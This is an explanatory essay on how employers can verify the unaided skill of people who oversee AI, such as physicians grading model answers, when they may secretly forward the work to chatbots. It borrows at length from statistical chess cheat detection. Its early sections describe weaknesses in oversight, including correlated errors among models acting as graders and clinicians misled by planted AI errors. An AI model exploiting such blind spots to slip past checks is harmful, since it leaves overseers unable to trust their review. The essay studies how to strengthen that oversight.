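# Verifying the skill of human overseers of AI when AI assistance leaves no trace

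## What an overseer's skill means and why it is hard to check

Human oversight of AI means having people check what AI systems produce and do. Chatbot companies pay people to grade answers, and hospitals ask doctors to review suggestions from diagnostic software. This assumes that these people can tell a good answer from a bad one by themselves. That assumption is harder to rely on now that anyone with such a job can pass the work to a chatbot.

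Suppose an AI company pays a physician to grade its model's answers to patients' questions. For each of several hundred answers, the physician must say whether it is medically correct. The physician pastes each one into another company's chatbot and submits the chatbot's verdict. The AI company receives a list of yes-or-no verdicts under a licensed doctor's name. The list looks just as it would if the physician had judged the answers without the chatbot, and most of the verdicts are probably right.

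The physician is invented, but firms have dismissed people for much the same thing. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes contractors who lost their jobs for using AI to do work meant to improve OpenAI's models. One of them said, "I just needed a little boost". Mercor, a company that supplies such contractors, told Cox that it hires them for their expertise and judgement. It is harder to establish how many evaluators do this secretly.

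### Who the overseers are

An overseer is anyone whose judgement others rely on to check an AI system or its output. Some overseers are evaluators, who grade, compare or review pieces of work. Evaluators include data raters, who score or compare a model's answers so that developers can train the model on the results, and peer reviewers, who judge scientific papers, some of which an AI may have helped to write. Red-teamers attack a system to find out how it can misbehave. Other overseers, such as a radiologist reading a scan that software has marked, supervise systems already in use.

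Employers usually infer the skill from a credential. For *SafeMed-R1* (2026), a medical language model, 160 paid physicians from 14 specialties reviewed questions and answers for relevance, factual correctness and sufficiency in a clinical setting. Reviewers needed formal training in clinical medicine and the ability to spot wrong options, logical errors and misleading content. Nearly half (47%) were first- or second-year residents. A diploma shows that someone was trained, but it is only indirect evidence that they can spot a misleading answer, since it shows what they could do when they were examined.

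The credential should guarantee unaided skill, which is how well the person performs without AI or other outside help. Assisted performance, which is how well the person and an AI tool perform together, can be high even when unaided skill is low.

### Why a right answer is not enough

Even if the verdicts the physician takes from an AI are mostly correct, they can still be a poor check. A check is useful when the first system is wrong, and language models tend to be wrong in the same places. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among three wrong options. The overlap was larger between more accurate models, even when different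 companies had built them. When one model graded the others, it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' errors grow more alike as the models improve.

Asking several chatbots does not help much, because their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on language reasoning, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the number of effectively independent votes is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ). On the main test φ was 0.391, so nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong on 9.1% of items, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges. Kohli estimates that human panels are roughly twice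 as independent as the models, though that estimate treats the human annotators as interchangeable.

There is an obvious objection. The chatbot may simply be a better grader than the physician, in which case the company has gained by the deception. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, supply the arithmetic for judging this. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that two checkers each accept as true, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that gets past both is then

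FA = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is what two unrelated checkers would both miss by chance, and the second is what their shared blind spots add. Suppose the company's model accepts 10% of false claims. If an equally good second model also checks them and ρ is 0.25, both models miss 3.25%. (Gorbett and colleagues measured about that correlation between the outputs of open-weight models, which anyone can download.) A physician who accepts 20% of false claims can be a better second check than that model, because if the physician's errors are unrelated to the first model's, only 2% of false claims get past both.

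The margin is thin, though, and in this example it disappears once the physician's errors correlate with the model's at about 0.10. Some correlation is likely because certain cases are hard for everyone. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) therefore argue in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that each hospital should measure the overlap between its clinicians' errors and the model's on its own cases before it relies on the pair. Accuracy also matters a good deal. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families instead of the same one, the correlation fell but the share of false claims that both models accepted hardly changed. A physician who uses a rival company's chatbot therefore does little to restore the check.

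Physicians can supply correct diagnoses that AI models miss. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, gave five models 2,133 written cases that physicians had also diagnosed. Each model listed five diagnoses per case, and the correct one was missing in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In 30% to 38% of those misses, an individual physician had named it, although four of the five models outperformed the average physician. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so these percentages probably overstate how often a physician would catch a model's miss today. The company in the opening case has unknowingly given up whatever remains of that benefit.

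The other loss comes when the AI fails and someone has to notice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had prepared them, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were correct, inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly and very experienced readers 82.3%. When the suggestions were wrong, those figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%. The gap between the two groups was therefore under three percentage points with good advice and about 26 points with bad advice. An employer who saw only assisted results from a period when the AI was right could not tell these readers apart.

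Those radiologists at least looked at the images. The 44 physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial in Pakistan, also worked on the cases themselves, each diagnosing six fictitious patients. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically, and they were free to ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% when the researchers had planted errors in the advice for three of the six cases. No group worked without AI, so the trial doesn't show how these physicians would have done alone. An evaluator who forwards each answer without reading it is even less likely to catch a planted error.

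### Two questions that come apart

An employer needs to find out both whether a person used help and whether that person has the skill. Any combination of answers is possible, so catching cheats settles only the first question.

| | Used AI help | Used no help |
|---|---|---|
| **Has the skill** | A specialist, short of time, who forwards the answers to a chatbot. The verdicts are the chatbot's, though the specialist could have done the work. | The evaluator the employer meant to hire. |
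| **Lacks the skill** | A person who could not have done the work and could not catch the chatbot's mistakes. | An honest evaluator whose own verdicts are unreliable. There is no misconduct to find. |

Detecting whether an evaluator used AI is a different problem from testing the evaluator's skill. An honest but incompetent evaluator would be cleared by even a perfect detector of AI use, and a specialist could pass a perfect skill test and then forward all the work to an AI. The two problems also require different evidence, because AI use is a fact about one occasion, while skill is a capacity that a person carries from job to job. However, a skill test provides little evidence unless the tester knows that the candidate took it without help.

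Neither answer guarantees that an overseer will make an effort. One contractor who had trained models for several AI companies told Cox about choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

It is difficult to tell from an evaluator's work whether they had help from AI. Software that detects AI writing relies on patterns of style and vocabulary, and a multiple-choice label has no text in which to find them, as Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. Agreement with a chatbot is also weak evidence of copying. If a physician and a chatbot each judge 90% of answers correctly, and their errors are unrelated, they will give the same yes-or-no verdict 82% of the time without any copying. Zhang and colleagues also allow for workers who answer some questions honestly and take the rest from an AI, which weakens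 any pattern the copying leaves.

### What chess offers

Chess players have faced the same temptation for two decades. An engine is a chess program that looks many moves ahead and scores every legal move, usually in hundredths of a pawn. The strongest engines play far better than any human, and one can run on a phone. A player who sees an engine's choice can play it, and it will look like any other move.

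Chess also has a common measure of skill, the Elo rating, named after Arpad Elo, who devised it. The rating is a number calculated from game results. If a player's rating exceeds the opponent's by d points, the player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A player rated 200 points above the opponent has an expected score of about 0.76, and a 400-point advantage raises it to about 0.91. A player who scores more than expected gains points, and one who scores less loses them, so the rating follows the player's results over time.

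*Fraught Issues in Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (Regan, 2023) puts adult beginners at about 600 and the lowest masters at 2200. It reports that in late 2023 Magnus Carlsen was the only player above 2800, while the engine Stockfish 16 was rated 3544. By the rating formula, a player at 2800 would expect to score between one and two points in a hundred games against Stockfish. The comparison is rough because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines, but nobody disputes that engines are stronger.

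Chess is the best-documented parallel to the overseer's case. Organisers and websites keep the moves of vast numbers of games, so a statistician can learn how players of each rating normally choose their moves, then use an engine to analyse a suspect's games move by move. Chess authorities have also had to decide how to act on the results when a player denies cheating, which few employers of AI evaluators have yet had to do in public.

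Detecting cheating in chess depends partly on having an engine, which overseers lack. The engine is much stronger than the suspected player and can assign a value to every move, and a departure from its first choice is usually a slightly worse move. Medical grading has no comparable standard. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese test of medical AI, two physicians graded the same 911 items and agreed on 75.6% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.512, where 1 is perfect agreement. When qualified graders disagree this often, a physician who departs from the majority, or from an AI, has not necessarily made a mistake.

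An AI also cannot take the engine's place merely because it is consistent. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) describes clinical decisions on which physicians disagreed. A typical model, asked the same question ten times, gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of cases. Consistent answers can also be wrong. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), eight AI-generated candidate answers all agreed on more than half the questions in each of three medical question sets, and between 13% and 22% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

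Ratings are another condition. Before a game, a tournament organiser can look up a player's rating, which predicts performance from past results. An employer of evaluators has only their degrees, job titles and perhaps specialties to go on, and it is not settled whose performance should set the standard. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) asks whether the human baseline should come from average or expert physicians, and from generalists or subspecialists. Without a rating, an employer who receives suspiciously good work has no agreed measure of how well that person should have done.

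The rules on outside help also differ. Chess forbids it during a game, so proving that a player had help proves an offence. For overseers, the rules depend on the job. Mercor's contracts prohibit language models, and Cox obtained an internal document, for people who review other contractors' work on OpenAI projects, that extends the ban to Grammarly and AI translation. The physicians in the Pakistani trial, by contrast, were allowed to consult ChatGPT whenever they liked. A doctor who supervises a diagnostic system in a hospital looks at the AI's output as part of the job, and people can reasonably disagree about whether such a doctor needs unaided skill at all.

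## How chess predicts what an unaided player would do

To show that a chess player had help, an investigator needs an estimate of how that player would have moved without it. The crudest method, move-matching, makes no such estimate. It counts how often the player chose the engine's top-ranked move and treats a high count as suspicious. A dispute at the 2006 world championship exposed the weakness of move-matching and led Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an international master (one title below grandmaster), to build a statistical model of unaided play. FIDE, the International Chess Federation, later adopted the model, and FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) approve no other method.

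### The accusation against Kramnik

In 2006, Vladimir Kramnik and Veselin Topalov played for the world title in Elista, Russia. According to Goldowsky's *How to Catch a Chess Cheater*, Topalov's team accused Kramnik of consulting an engine during trips to his private bathroom, and Kramnik forfeited the fifth game in protest. On 4 October, Topalov's manager, Silvio Danailov, published a letter counting how often Kramnik's moves had matched the first choice of Fritz 9, a commercial engine (reproduced in ChessBase's *Silvio Danailov accuses Kramnik of using Fritz 9*, 2006). Danailov counted only the moves after each game had left known opening theory. He reported matches for 40 of 46 moves (87%) in the second game and 78% across five games.

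The letter was careless, listing 46 moves after theory for a game that lasted 38, but its figure for the second game was about right. Regan reran that game on Fritz 9 for *Testing Team Topalov's Claims of Cheating at Chess* (2006) and got a match rate of 85%. He then looked at Kramnik's alternatives and counted 25 of the 46 moves as basically forced, so a strong player would have found them without help. Among the other 21, the matches looked random. In the third game, Topalov matched Fritz more often than Kramnik did.

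Jason Buczyna analysed the game with another engine, Rybka, and found that 30 of Kramnik's last 32 moves matched its choices, 16 of them in a row. He thought the rate was still unusually high after he removed forced moves and ties, but Regan replied by email that hardly any of the matches had involved a real choice (Buczyna and Regan 2006). Neither could settle the point, because nobody had yet worked out how often an honest player of Kramnik's strength would match an engine in those positions.

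In an expert report for FIDE's ethics commission, Regan (2017) used his finished model to estimate that any player of Kramnik's class would match over 80% of the time in the second half of that game, compared with about 58% for top players in ordinary positions. Kramnik's actual rate was still modestly higher. If the expected rate was exactly 80%, an honest player would match 30 or more times in 32 about 3% of the time. But Kramnik's accusers had several games to choose from and naturally drew attention to the most striking one.

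Positions can affect the match rate more than skill does. Regan (2025) told tournament officials in *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* that the expected rate rises only from 39% to 61% across the whole range of FIDE ratings, from 1400 to 2800. But a player rated 2700 would match more than 80% of the time in Kramnik's positions and under 47% in positions from a tournament between engines, according to Regan (2013) in *Statistics and Analytics in Chess*.

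That talk also gives an example from an elite tournament at Montreal in 1979, where Mikhail Tal and Anatoly Karpov shared first place. Tal had the highest match rate in the field, at 61.6%, and Karpov, the world champion at the time, had the lowest, at 49.9%. Regan's model gave expected rates of 56.8% for Tal's positions and 51.0% for Karpov's, so about half of the gap came from the kinds of position they reached.

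### Honest games that look like cheating

In *On the limits of engine analysis for cheating detection in chess*, Barnes and Hernandez-Castro (2015) searched for games that were certainly or almost certainly honest but that a simple engine comparison would flag. According to chess-brabo's blog post about the paper, *Automatic detection of cheating* (2015), they took 120,000 games from 2005 or earlier and skipped the opening moves that earlier players had already made. An engine analysed every game quickly, then the most suspicious ones more deeply, until 250 were left for the most thorough analysis.

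Chess players made long runs of perfect moves before chess computers existed. Paul Morphy played ten in a row after the opening in a game in 1857, and Max Weiss played 26 in New York in 1889. Barnes and Hernandez-Castro conclude that the risk of false positives is serious and that the moves of a single game are generally unsafe as evidence of cheating.

A search through 120,000 games is bound to find flukes, and forced moves make them much more common. If a player has a 60% chance of matching on each move, the chance of 26 matches in a row is about 1 in 600,000, but at 80% it is about 1 in 330. A run of matches therefore means very little until someone has estimated how likely each match was.

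Barnes and Hernandez-Castro show that a game has no definitive engine match rate. The figure changes with the engine's search depth, and it can change between identical runs if the engine uses several processor threads. An accuser can also inflate it unintentionally. An engine's top-ranked move often changes early in a search, and Regan notes that someone who already suspects a player may count a match if the player's move was ranked first at any point.

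### From move values to probabilities

Regan's model predicts which moves players with a given rating would choose in the positions the suspect faced. Its only inputs are the engine's value for each legal move and the player's rating, so it has no information about the pieces or the layout of the board.

The main idea, set out in Regan and Haworth's *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011), is that players are more likely to find the best move when it is much better than the alternatives than when it is only slightly better. If five moves are almost equal and all the others are far worse, each of the five should have about a 20% chance of being played.

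The model starts with how much each move loses compared with the best move. It scales these losses because players care less about a small loss when one side is well ahead. In the 2011 version, a tiny loss in a position where one side leads by x pawns has weight 1/(1 + x). Going from an equal position to one pawn down is then a scaled loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, while going from three pawns ahead to two is a scaled loss of ln 4 − ln 3, or about 0.29. The symbol dᵢ denotes the scaled loss of move i, so the best move has d₁ = 0.

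The player's rating determines two further numbers. Sensitivity, s, describes how well the player notices small differences in value, and a lower s is better. Consistency, c, describes how reliably the player avoids large mistakes, and a higher c is better. Regan (2024), in *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, gives two ways to turn these numbers into the probability pᵢ of each move. The log-linear formula makes each probability a multiple of the best move's probability:

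pᵢ = p₁ · exp(−(dᵢ/s)^c)

The double-log formula makes it a power of the best move's probability:

pᵢ = p₁^exp((dᵢ/s)^c)

In both cases the probabilities must add up to 1, which determines p₁.

Suppose a position has three legal moves with scaled losses of 0, 0.1 and 0.5. With s = 0.02623 and c = 0.36474, the values Regan fitted to Tal's moves at Montreal, (dᵢ/s)^c is about 1.63 for the middle move and 2.93 for the worst. In the log-linear formula, the middle move is exp(−1.63) = 0.196 times as likely as the best, and the worst is exp(−2.93) = 0.053 times as likely. Dividing 1, 0.196 and 0.053 by their sum gives probabilities of 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04.

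The double-log formula takes one more step. Since exp(1.63) is about 5.1 and exp(2.93) about 18.7, p₁ has to satisfy

p₁ + p₁^5.1 + p₁^18.7 = 1

Solving this numerically gives p₁ ≈ 0.756. The middle move then has a probability of 0.239 and the worst move 0.005. The middle move gets more probability than under the log-linear formula, and the worst move gets much less.

Regan uses the double-log formula because it fits real games better than the log-linear formula, which is standard in economics and AI. When he fitted the log-linear formula to chess, it grossly underestimated how often people play the second- and third-best moves, while the double-log formula underestimates this only slightly.

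The same position shows how ratings enter. Regan and Haworth fitted s = 0.080 and c = 0.513 to players rated 2700, and s = 0.168 and c = 0.436 to players rated 1600. (They used a different engine, so these values are not comparable with Tal's.) The double-log formula then gives:

| Scaled loss of the move | Probability at 2700 | Probability at 1600 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
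| 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.08 |

The stronger player finds the best move only a little more often than the weaker one, who makes the serious mistake about eleven times as often. A tester who counted only right answers would miss most of the difference between them.

Regan and Haworth obtained these settings from more than 6,000 games in which both players' ratings were close to a round number such as 2700 or 2600. *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds* (Regan, 2025) describes how Regan has since extended the training to in-person games from 2010 to 2019, with a marker every 25 rating points from 1025 to 2825. At each marker, he chooses the settings that make the predicted number of matches and the predicted total loss equal the actual ones. Newer versions also account for moves that look good in a shallow search but bad in a deeper one. As a result, the model gives an inferior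 move the highest probability in about 15% of positions.

The settings are typical of players at the suspect's rating and are not drawn from the suspect's own past games. Regan describes this as judgement by one's peers. It prevents an investigator from tailoring the standard to the accused, but it also lets a player argue that their style is too unusual for those settings, as Regan accepts in the 2017 report.

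### Three tests and one z-score

Once every move has a probability, Regan treats each decision as the roll of a 1,000-sided die. If the model gives a knight move a probability of 0.375, that move occupies 375 of the faces. Let p₁,ₜ be the probability of the engine's first choice at turn t. If the rolls are independent, the expected number of matches is the sum of these probabilities,

expected matches = Σ p₁,ₜ

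and the variance is

variance = Σ p₁,ₜ(1 − p₁,ₜ)

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The z-score is the actual number minus the expected number, divided by the standard deviation.

This calculation accounts for forced moves. A move with a probability of 0.98 adds 0.98 to the expected count, so matching it puts a player only 0.02 of a match ahead of the prediction, compared with 0.7 for a move with a probability of 0.3. In Kramnik's second game, most of the matches were on high-probability moves.

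Regan runs three tests of this type. Move-matching counts how often the player chose the engine's first choice. The equal-top-value test also counts moves that the engine scores as equal to its first choice, because 8–10% of positions have more than one best move. Average scaled difference measures how much value the player lost per move, so it reflects both the number and the severity of mistakes, and a player who lost too little is suspicious.

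The 2017 report includes a complete worked case covering a player's first nine games in a tournament, after which the player's rating was 2236. Regan left out the first eight moves of each game, later moves that were known theory, repeated positions, and positions where one side led by more than three pawns. That left 288 moves. He used settings for a slightly higher rating, 2260, to give the player the benefit of the doubt.

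| Test | Expected | Actual | Unadjusted z | Adjustment | Final z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move-matching | 146.5 matches | 181 | 4.41 | ÷ 1.15 | 3.83 |
| Equal-top-value | 169.1 matches | 208 | 5.07 | ÷ 1.2 | 4.23 |
| Scaled difference | 24.92 pawns lost | 7.27 | 6.60 | ÷ 1.4 | 4.71 |

The adjustments are needed because comparing moves to rolls of a die is a simplification. Consecutive moves often belong to one plan, so 288 moves contain somewhat less information than 288 independent decisions would.

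The three results are strongly correlated, since a player who matches the engine more often also loses less value. Regan assumes that the two matching tests are perfectly correlated and that each has a correlation of 0.75 with the scaled difference. The variance of the sum of the three z-scores is then 3 + 2(1 + 0.75 + 0.75) = 8, so he divides the sum by √8, which gives 4.52. Judging how strongly such a score suggests cheating takes a separate calculation, because it depends on how common cheating is.

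The case also supports Barnes and Hernandez-Castro's point about engines. The official figure came from an old version of Rybka, which Regan kept as a fixed standard. He repeated the test with three other engines and got combined z-scores of 4.50, 4.69 and 3.00. An honest player would score 4.5 or more by chance about once in 300,000 tournaments, and 3.0 or more about once in 740. All four results agree in direction, but the scores differ enough that anyone who quotes a z-score for a set of games has to name the engine.

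In 2017, a full test of a typical game took four to eight hours on one processor core, because the engine had to evaluate every reasonable move in every position. Regan therefore screens players first with a simpler tally of matches and lost value, adjusted for rating, which takes five to ten minutes per game. Screening does not account for how forcing the positions were, so when a player stands out, the full test most often shows that the positions were more clear-cut than usual and the player's z-score is unremarkable.

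### Checking the model on honest players

A z-score is reliable only if honest players get high ones no more often than the bell curve predicts. Regan checks this with artificial players. He draws games at random from different people with about the same rating, treats them as one person's tournament, and calculates the z-scores. He repeats this many times and compares the results with the bell curve. He used such trials to find how much to shrink the scores so that high ones were not too frequent, which produced the adjustments of 1.15, 1.2 and 1.4. In *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*, Regan (2024) says that he has now run millions of trials with these "Frankenstein Players".

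A player assembled from nine different people's games may not resemble a real one, because a real person's good form can last a whole week and connect their games. University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 6A*, a set of notes for Regan's graduate seminar, acknowledges this problem. Because of it, Regan also checks the z-scores of actual entrants in large tournaments.

The notes include one such tournament, the 2024 Cambridge International Open, with 28,176 analysed moves. After Regan fitted the model to the tournament's match rate and average loss, the model predicted that players would choose the engine's second move 17.7% of the time and its third move 9.1% of the time. The actual figures were 18.0% and 9.2%. The model was much worse at predicting the type of move. For example, it predicted that 22.0% of moves would be captures, but 27.6% were. The three tests do not depend on the type of move,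 so these errors need not make them unfair, but the model is clearly missing something about how people choose.

All of this evidence concerns false accusations. There is far less evidence about how many cheats the model misses, because measuring that requires confirmed cheats. According to the seminar notes, in-person chess still has too few of them.

The prediction also depends on an accurate rating. Children and teenagers often improve faster than their ratings rise, and the gap grew when the pandemic stopped most official tournaments. Regan now adds an estimated improvement to young players' ratings before testing them, roughly 15 points a month for teenagers and 25 for children under 12. In large open tournaments, he often has to do this for more than half the entrants.

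A wrong rating distorts the test more when the sample is larger. According to Regan's 2013 figures, each 100 rating points raise the expected match rate by about 1.5 percentage points. Over 200 moves, an honest player whose rating is 100 points too low will make about three extra matches, well within the standard deviation of about seven. Over 9,000 moves, or some 300 games, the same player will make 135 extra matches, while the standard deviation is only about 47, so the player's z-score will be close to 3 without any cheating. An employer who tested evaluators against an outdated estimate of their ability would have the same problem, and collecting more of their work would make it worse.

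### Estimating skill from the moves

The z-score measures how far a player departed from expectations, which bears on whether the player had help. Regan also runs the model in reverse to estimate skill. He finds the values of s and c that make the predicted matches and losses in a set of games equal the actual ones, then converts those values to an Elo rating, which he calls the Intrinsic Performance Rating.

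An ordinary rating needs many games because each game gives only one result, which depends partly on the opponent. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, points out that a professional may play only 50 games a year. But each game contains dozens of decisions, and an engine can assess them all.

Karpov's and Tal's games at Montreal show how much this helps. Karpov was rated 2705 before the event and Tal 2615. Regan's 2024 lecture gives Karpov an Intrinsic Performance Rating of 2625 ± 155 and Tal one of 2730 ± 185. Karpov had better sensitivity (0.01558, compared with 0.02623 for Tal), which fits his reputation for accumulating small advantages. Tal had better consistency (0.36474, compared with 0.30702 for Karpov), which fits his reputation for surviving wild complications.

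The error bars cover two standard deviations in each direction, so Karpov's range runs from 2470 to 2780. That spans the usual chess classes from strong international master to world title contender. Tal's range is wider. His estimate is 105 points higher than Karpov's, but the uncertainty in that difference is about 240 points, so these games do not show who played better.

The error bars are wide because skill affects each decision only slightly. Eighteen games provide perhaps 540 usable moves, few enough that chance alone can shift a player's match rate by more than four percentage points either way. That is the difference between players almost 300 rating points apart. Accounting for the size of the mistakes narrows the range, but only to the 155 or 185 points that Regan reports.

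This uncertainty makes it hard to certify a player from one event. If the certificate required the whole range to lie above 2500, a typical grandmaster's rating, Karpov, the world champion, would fail even after sharing first place in an elite tournament. If it required only the estimate to be above 2500, Karpov would pass, but so would many weaker players who had a good week.

Error bars shrink with the square root of the number of decisions, so narrowing them from 155 points to 50 takes nearly ten times as many moves. The Montreal results confirm this, since the games of all ten players together give an estimate of 2575 ± 50. At the Cambridge tournament, 28,176 moves reduced the uncertainty to about 25 points. At the other extreme, an example in Regan's 2025 lecture uses 151 moves by eight-year-olds and gives an estimate of 2935 ± 555.

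Regan does not use Intrinsic Performance Ratings (IPRs) to decide cases. "The IPR does not have forensic standing," he told Goldowsky. The z-score is more reliable because its settings come from very large training sets, whereas the IPR's come from one player's few games. The IPR also doesn't measure how well a player sets the opponent difficult problems, which was much of what made Tal strong.

An Intrinsic Performance Rating also can't separate a player's skill from an engine's. The player in the 2017 report, rated 2236, had an Intrinsic Performance Rating of about 3110 ± 105, while Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov occasionally reached the high 2900s. If the player used an engine, 3110 measures the player and the engine together and is almost no evidence of how well the player would have done alone.

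The estimate also depends on which decisions the tester includes. In the 2025 lecture, Regan sorted the moves of players rated between 2000 and 2200 at the 2024 World Senior Team Championship by how long they had thought. On moves made within ten seconds, their Intrinsic Performance Rating was 3235 ± 90, far above any human. On moves that took five to ten minutes, it was 1460 ± 85, the level of a club player. The gap arose because the players moved quickly when the answer was easy to see and slowly when it was not, and the engine's values capture only part of that difference.

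## From an unusual result to a probability of cheating

In the worked case from 2017, the player's combined z-score was 4.52, and an honest player would reach 4.5 by chance about once in 300,000 tournaments. The z-score measures how rare such a result is among honest players. The odds that the player cheated also depend on how many players cheat and how often cheats get such a result, so we can't conclude that they are 300,000 to 1.

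### The coin-flip scale

Regan explains z-scores to arbiters, the officials who supervise chess tournaments, by comparing moves with coin flips. Someone who flips a fair coin 100 times should expect 50 heads, with a standard deviation of √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5. Getting 55 heads is one standard deviation above 50, so z = 1, and 65 heads gives z = 3.

A player rated about 2100 matches the first choice of the chess engine Stockfish 16 on about 50 moves in 100, so the same numbers apply to that player's games. Under a normal distribution, an honest player reaches z = 4 or higher once in 31,574 attempts and z = 5 or higher once in about 3.5 million.

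Regan's quick screening compares a player's matches and lost value, normally over moves 9 to 60, with broad averages for their rating. It gives each player a score on a scale where 50 is typical and each standard deviation is worth 5 points. Regan (2022), in *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, treats 65 as an amber alert, 70 as orange and 75 as red. Arbiters can have the scores for a whole tournament within an hour of the last game. They may dismiss a complaint about a player who scored under 60 unless it comes with more specific evidence.

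The slower full test often clears a flagged player because it makes a separate prediction for each position and so allows for obvious moves. Suppose that 20 of every 100 ordinary positions have an obvious best move that everyone finds. A player who normally matches 50 times in 100 must match on 30 of the other 80, or 37.5%. If this player's games contained 40 obvious moves, the expected number of matches would be 40 + 0.375 × 60 = 62.5. The standard deviation would shrink to √(60 × 0.375 × 0.625), or about 3.75, because the obvious moves add no uncertainty. A player with 65 matches would score an alarming 65 in screening but have an unremarkable z-score of 0.67 in the full test.

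Regan gives an example of how far off screening can be. In 2023, a player rated in the 1400s received a screening score of 75 after winning only four points from nine games. If screening scores followed the bell curve exactly, a 75 would occur once in about 3.5 million results. It seems likelier that the averages fit that player's games poorly than that the score arose by chance, or that the player used an engine and still lost most of the points.

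Regan avoids the z-scale in screening partly to remind officials not to judge anyone by a screening score. In *Doing Science Faithfully*, Regan (2026) recalls a remark from a 2007 phone call about what chess officials want from a tool: "People want to be able to push a button, and get a number." He says he designed his system to do the opposite, and someone still has to run the full test by hand.

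### The base rate

Bayes' rule converts a z-score into odds of cheating:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (share of cheats who score this high ÷ share of honest players who score this high)

The odds before the test come from the base rate, the share of players who cheat. Regan estimates it at 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000 for in-person chess. For online chess, he estimates 1 in 200 to 1 in 50, with a higher rate for children.

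If we assume for now that every cheat would score at least z = 4, the ratio in the formula for a player with that score is 31,574. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the odds of cheating are 1 to 9,999 before the test and 31,574 ÷ 9,999, or about 3 to 1, afterwards. In a group of 315,740 players, about 32 cheats and 10 honest players would reach that score, so an official who punished all of them would be wrong about a quarter of the time. With a base rate of 1 in 50, the odds after the test are 31,574 ÷ 49, or about 644 to 1.

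The same calculation for other scores gives these odds of cheating:

| z-score | Frequency among honest players | Base rate 1 in 10,000 | Base rate 1 in 100 | Base rate 1 in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.54 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 to 2 | 51 to 1 | 102 to 1 |
| 4.00 | 1 in 31,574 | 3 to 1 | 319 to 1 | 644 to 1 |
| 4.25 | 1 in 94,000 | 9 to 1 | 950 to 1 | 1,900 to 1 |
| 5.00 | 1 in 3.5 million | 350 to 1 | 35,000 to 1 | 71,000 to 1 |

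These odds are upper limits, because some cheats will score lower. If only one cheat in ten reaches z = 4, the odds that a player with that score cheated fall to 64 to 1 online and about 1 to 3 in person, so the in-person player is probably innocent.

Regan disagrees, arguing that the odds stay the same because a test that misses most cheats is also less likely to give a high score to an honest player who has a brilliant week. That would be true if the test gave high scores less often to cheats and honest players alike. But Regan calibrates his z-scores so that honest players score 4 or more about as often as the bell curve predicts, and that rate does not fall when the test misses more cheats.

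The base rate is also uncertain. Regan (2020), in *The Doomsday Argument in Chess*, says he based his in-person estimate on dozens of known cases from the previous decade, and nobody can count the cheats who escaped notice. Some analysts prefer to leave the base rate out. *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes* (2024) notes that European forensic guidelines call for a Bayesian approach, but that other statistical reports on its bridge and baseball cases did not fully adopt one, usually because their writers considered prior beliefs subjective. Leaving out the base rate still involves an assumption about it, because anyone who reads z = 4 as odds of 31,574 to 1 of cheating is in effect assuming that half of all players cheat.

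### Many players, few cheats

FIDE events with prizes produce nearly 100,000 player-results a year, each covering one player in one tournament. If every player were honest, about three of those results would still reach z = 4. Regan notes that an open tournament with 500 players should produce about ten z-scores above 2.05 without any cheating. An official who notices a high score therefore has to ask how many other players could have produced one that weekend, month or year. Regan calls this the look-elsewhere effect.

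Under Bayes' rule, the number of players does not change the odds that a flagged player is guilty, because doubling the number of players doubles both the guilty and the innocent people above the threshold. But having twice as many players also puts twice as many innocent people at risk of punishment each year, and the thresholds must also account for this.

### FIDE's thresholds

For in-person chess, FIDE sets the threshold at 5.00 when the moves are the only evidence. A score above it creates a presumption of cheating that the player has to rebut. FIDE wants its thresholds to meet the Court of Arbitration for Sport's standard of "comfortable satisfaction", which lies between the balance of probability and proof beyond reasonable doubt. For chess, FIDE takes this to mean 99% to 99.9% confidence.

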